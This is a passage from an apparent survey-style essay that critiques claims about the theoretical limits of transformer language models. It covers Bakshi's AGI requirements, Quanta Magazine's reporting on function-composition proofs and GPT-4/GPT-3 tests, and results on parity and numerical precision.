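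The conclusion also depends on what counts as intelligence. Bui distinguishes a "top-down" approach, which attributes intelligence to anything that shows the right observable behaviour, from a "ground-up" one. On the top-down approach, a network that behaved intelligently would count as intelligent whatever its structure. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to "current" networks and does not rule out intelligence in networks that do reorganise themselves. Bui also outlines principles for a richer design.

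Bakshi's conclusion covers any single advance, including future ones. The paper lists 23 properties that general intelligence requires, such as symbol grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. It groups the evidence into four levels of description: computation, evolution and development, law, and economic incentives. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Bakshi argues that the concepts of one level cannot be reduced to those of another, and infers that progress at one level does not by itself bring progress at the others.

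The inference doesn't follow, because things can have a common cause without having a common explanation. Nobody can define a price in purely physical terms, since people can pay it with coins, banknotes or entries in bank records. But a physical event such as a frost can raise the price of coffee and change farmers' plans. Similarly, one change in how a system learns could affect many of the properties on the list, even if no common theory explains them.

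Another difficulty is that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Someone who had only seen birds fly might list feathers as a requirement for flight. Bakshi recognises this danger and keeps only properties that any general intelligence would need, but deciding which properties qualify requires judgements about minds that nobody has observed. Some of the legal evidence also concerns status more than ability. Bakshi notes that an agent without grounded symbols could not be a witness or sign a contract, but a young child cannot sign a contract either and can still learn a wide range of skills.

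Bakshi explicitly states much of the paper's scope. Bakshi analyzes only six of the 23 properties in full, and accepts that architectures already under development may provide some of them. Bakshi also makes five predictions and gives, for each, a type of benchmark and a result that would refute it. The thesis does not rule out that several advances together could produce AGI.

### How the press reported one result

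Quanta Magazine reported on the theorems about function composition, in which a model has to chain facts. The article accurately describes the first proof as applying to a single layer and notes that its practical implications were unclear. It then describes the later proof for several layers and concludes that some such problems will "always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs".

This sentence can mean either that each transformer has some problem too large for it or that a single problem is too large for all transformers. Only the first reading follows from the theorem. Binghui Peng, one of its authors, explains in the Quanta Magazine article that larger models can solve much harder problems but will fail on still harder ones. Near the end, the article correctly states the result as a limit on "a given system's abilities", but it does not mention that the theorem's threshold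 is far too low to exclude practical models.

The article also combines the proofs with experiments by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues. They tested GPT-4 on versions of Einstein's riddle, in which clues determine who lives in which house. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

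The team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including products of two three-digit numbers and of a two-digit and a four-digit number. The model then multiplied four-digit numbers by three-digit ones correctly only 2% of the time, which is good evidence that it had not learned a general method. Tests of two models cannot establish Quanta Magazine's broader claim that models trained only to predict the next word are "fundamentally limited" in such reasoning. Most leading models also now receive further training in reasoning.

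The headline refers to "chatbot software", which again widens the class of systems. A chatbot can write out intermediate results or use a calculator, while the theorems concern a network that answers immediately. The article discusses chain of thought at length, so the full text gives a more accurate picture than the headline.

### Why theoretical results seem to contradict each other

Strobl and colleagues warn in their survey that differing assumptions have led to "seemingly contradictory" results about transformers. For example, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* reports that early proofs showed transformers cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), while recent constructions show that they can.

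The early proofs and the recent constructions are both correct, but they concern different versions of the transformer. The early proofs assume that each attention head reads only one position. The recent constructions use ordinary attention, which can average over all positions. In a string of eight symbols with five ones, the average is 5/8, and multiplying it by the length gives the number of ones. These constructions also need position encodings whose values grow fast enough with the length.

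Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a fixed number of bits of numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC0, which constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates. This class excludes parity. The result holds even with a chain of thought that grows with the logarithm of the input length. One reason is that equal attention to $n$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, this happens only above about 33 million tokens, so it would not affect a model with a million-token window.

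*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that several other differences in assumptions do not change the power of transformers that receive extra filler tokens. If precision grows with input length, making it grow faster than logarithmically adds no power, and neither does making the vectors longer. Ordinary attention is also no more powerful than a simplified form that averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

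The same paper warns against letting a designer choose different parameters for each input length without a single method that produces them all. The designer could then build answers to the halting problem into the parameters, much as an ideal analog network can hold them in an uncomputable weight.

Mohsin and colleagues criticise earlier surveys of language models' limitations as descriptive and lacking a formal framework. But a description of a failure at least identifies the model and the test. A framework that covers computability, training data and attention together has to keep the assumptions about each separate, or readers will think a proof about one makes the conclusions about all three equally certain.

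Positive results can be overstated as well. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the theory concerns what transformers can express rather than what they learn. For example, earlier theorems suggest that a transformer with a chain of thought should benefit from more precise internal numbers, but *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that moving from 16 to 32 bits has a negligible effect. The paper bases its own proofs on more realistic assumptions about rounding and attention, but cautions that these proofs do not guarantee that a model will learn the tasks it can express.
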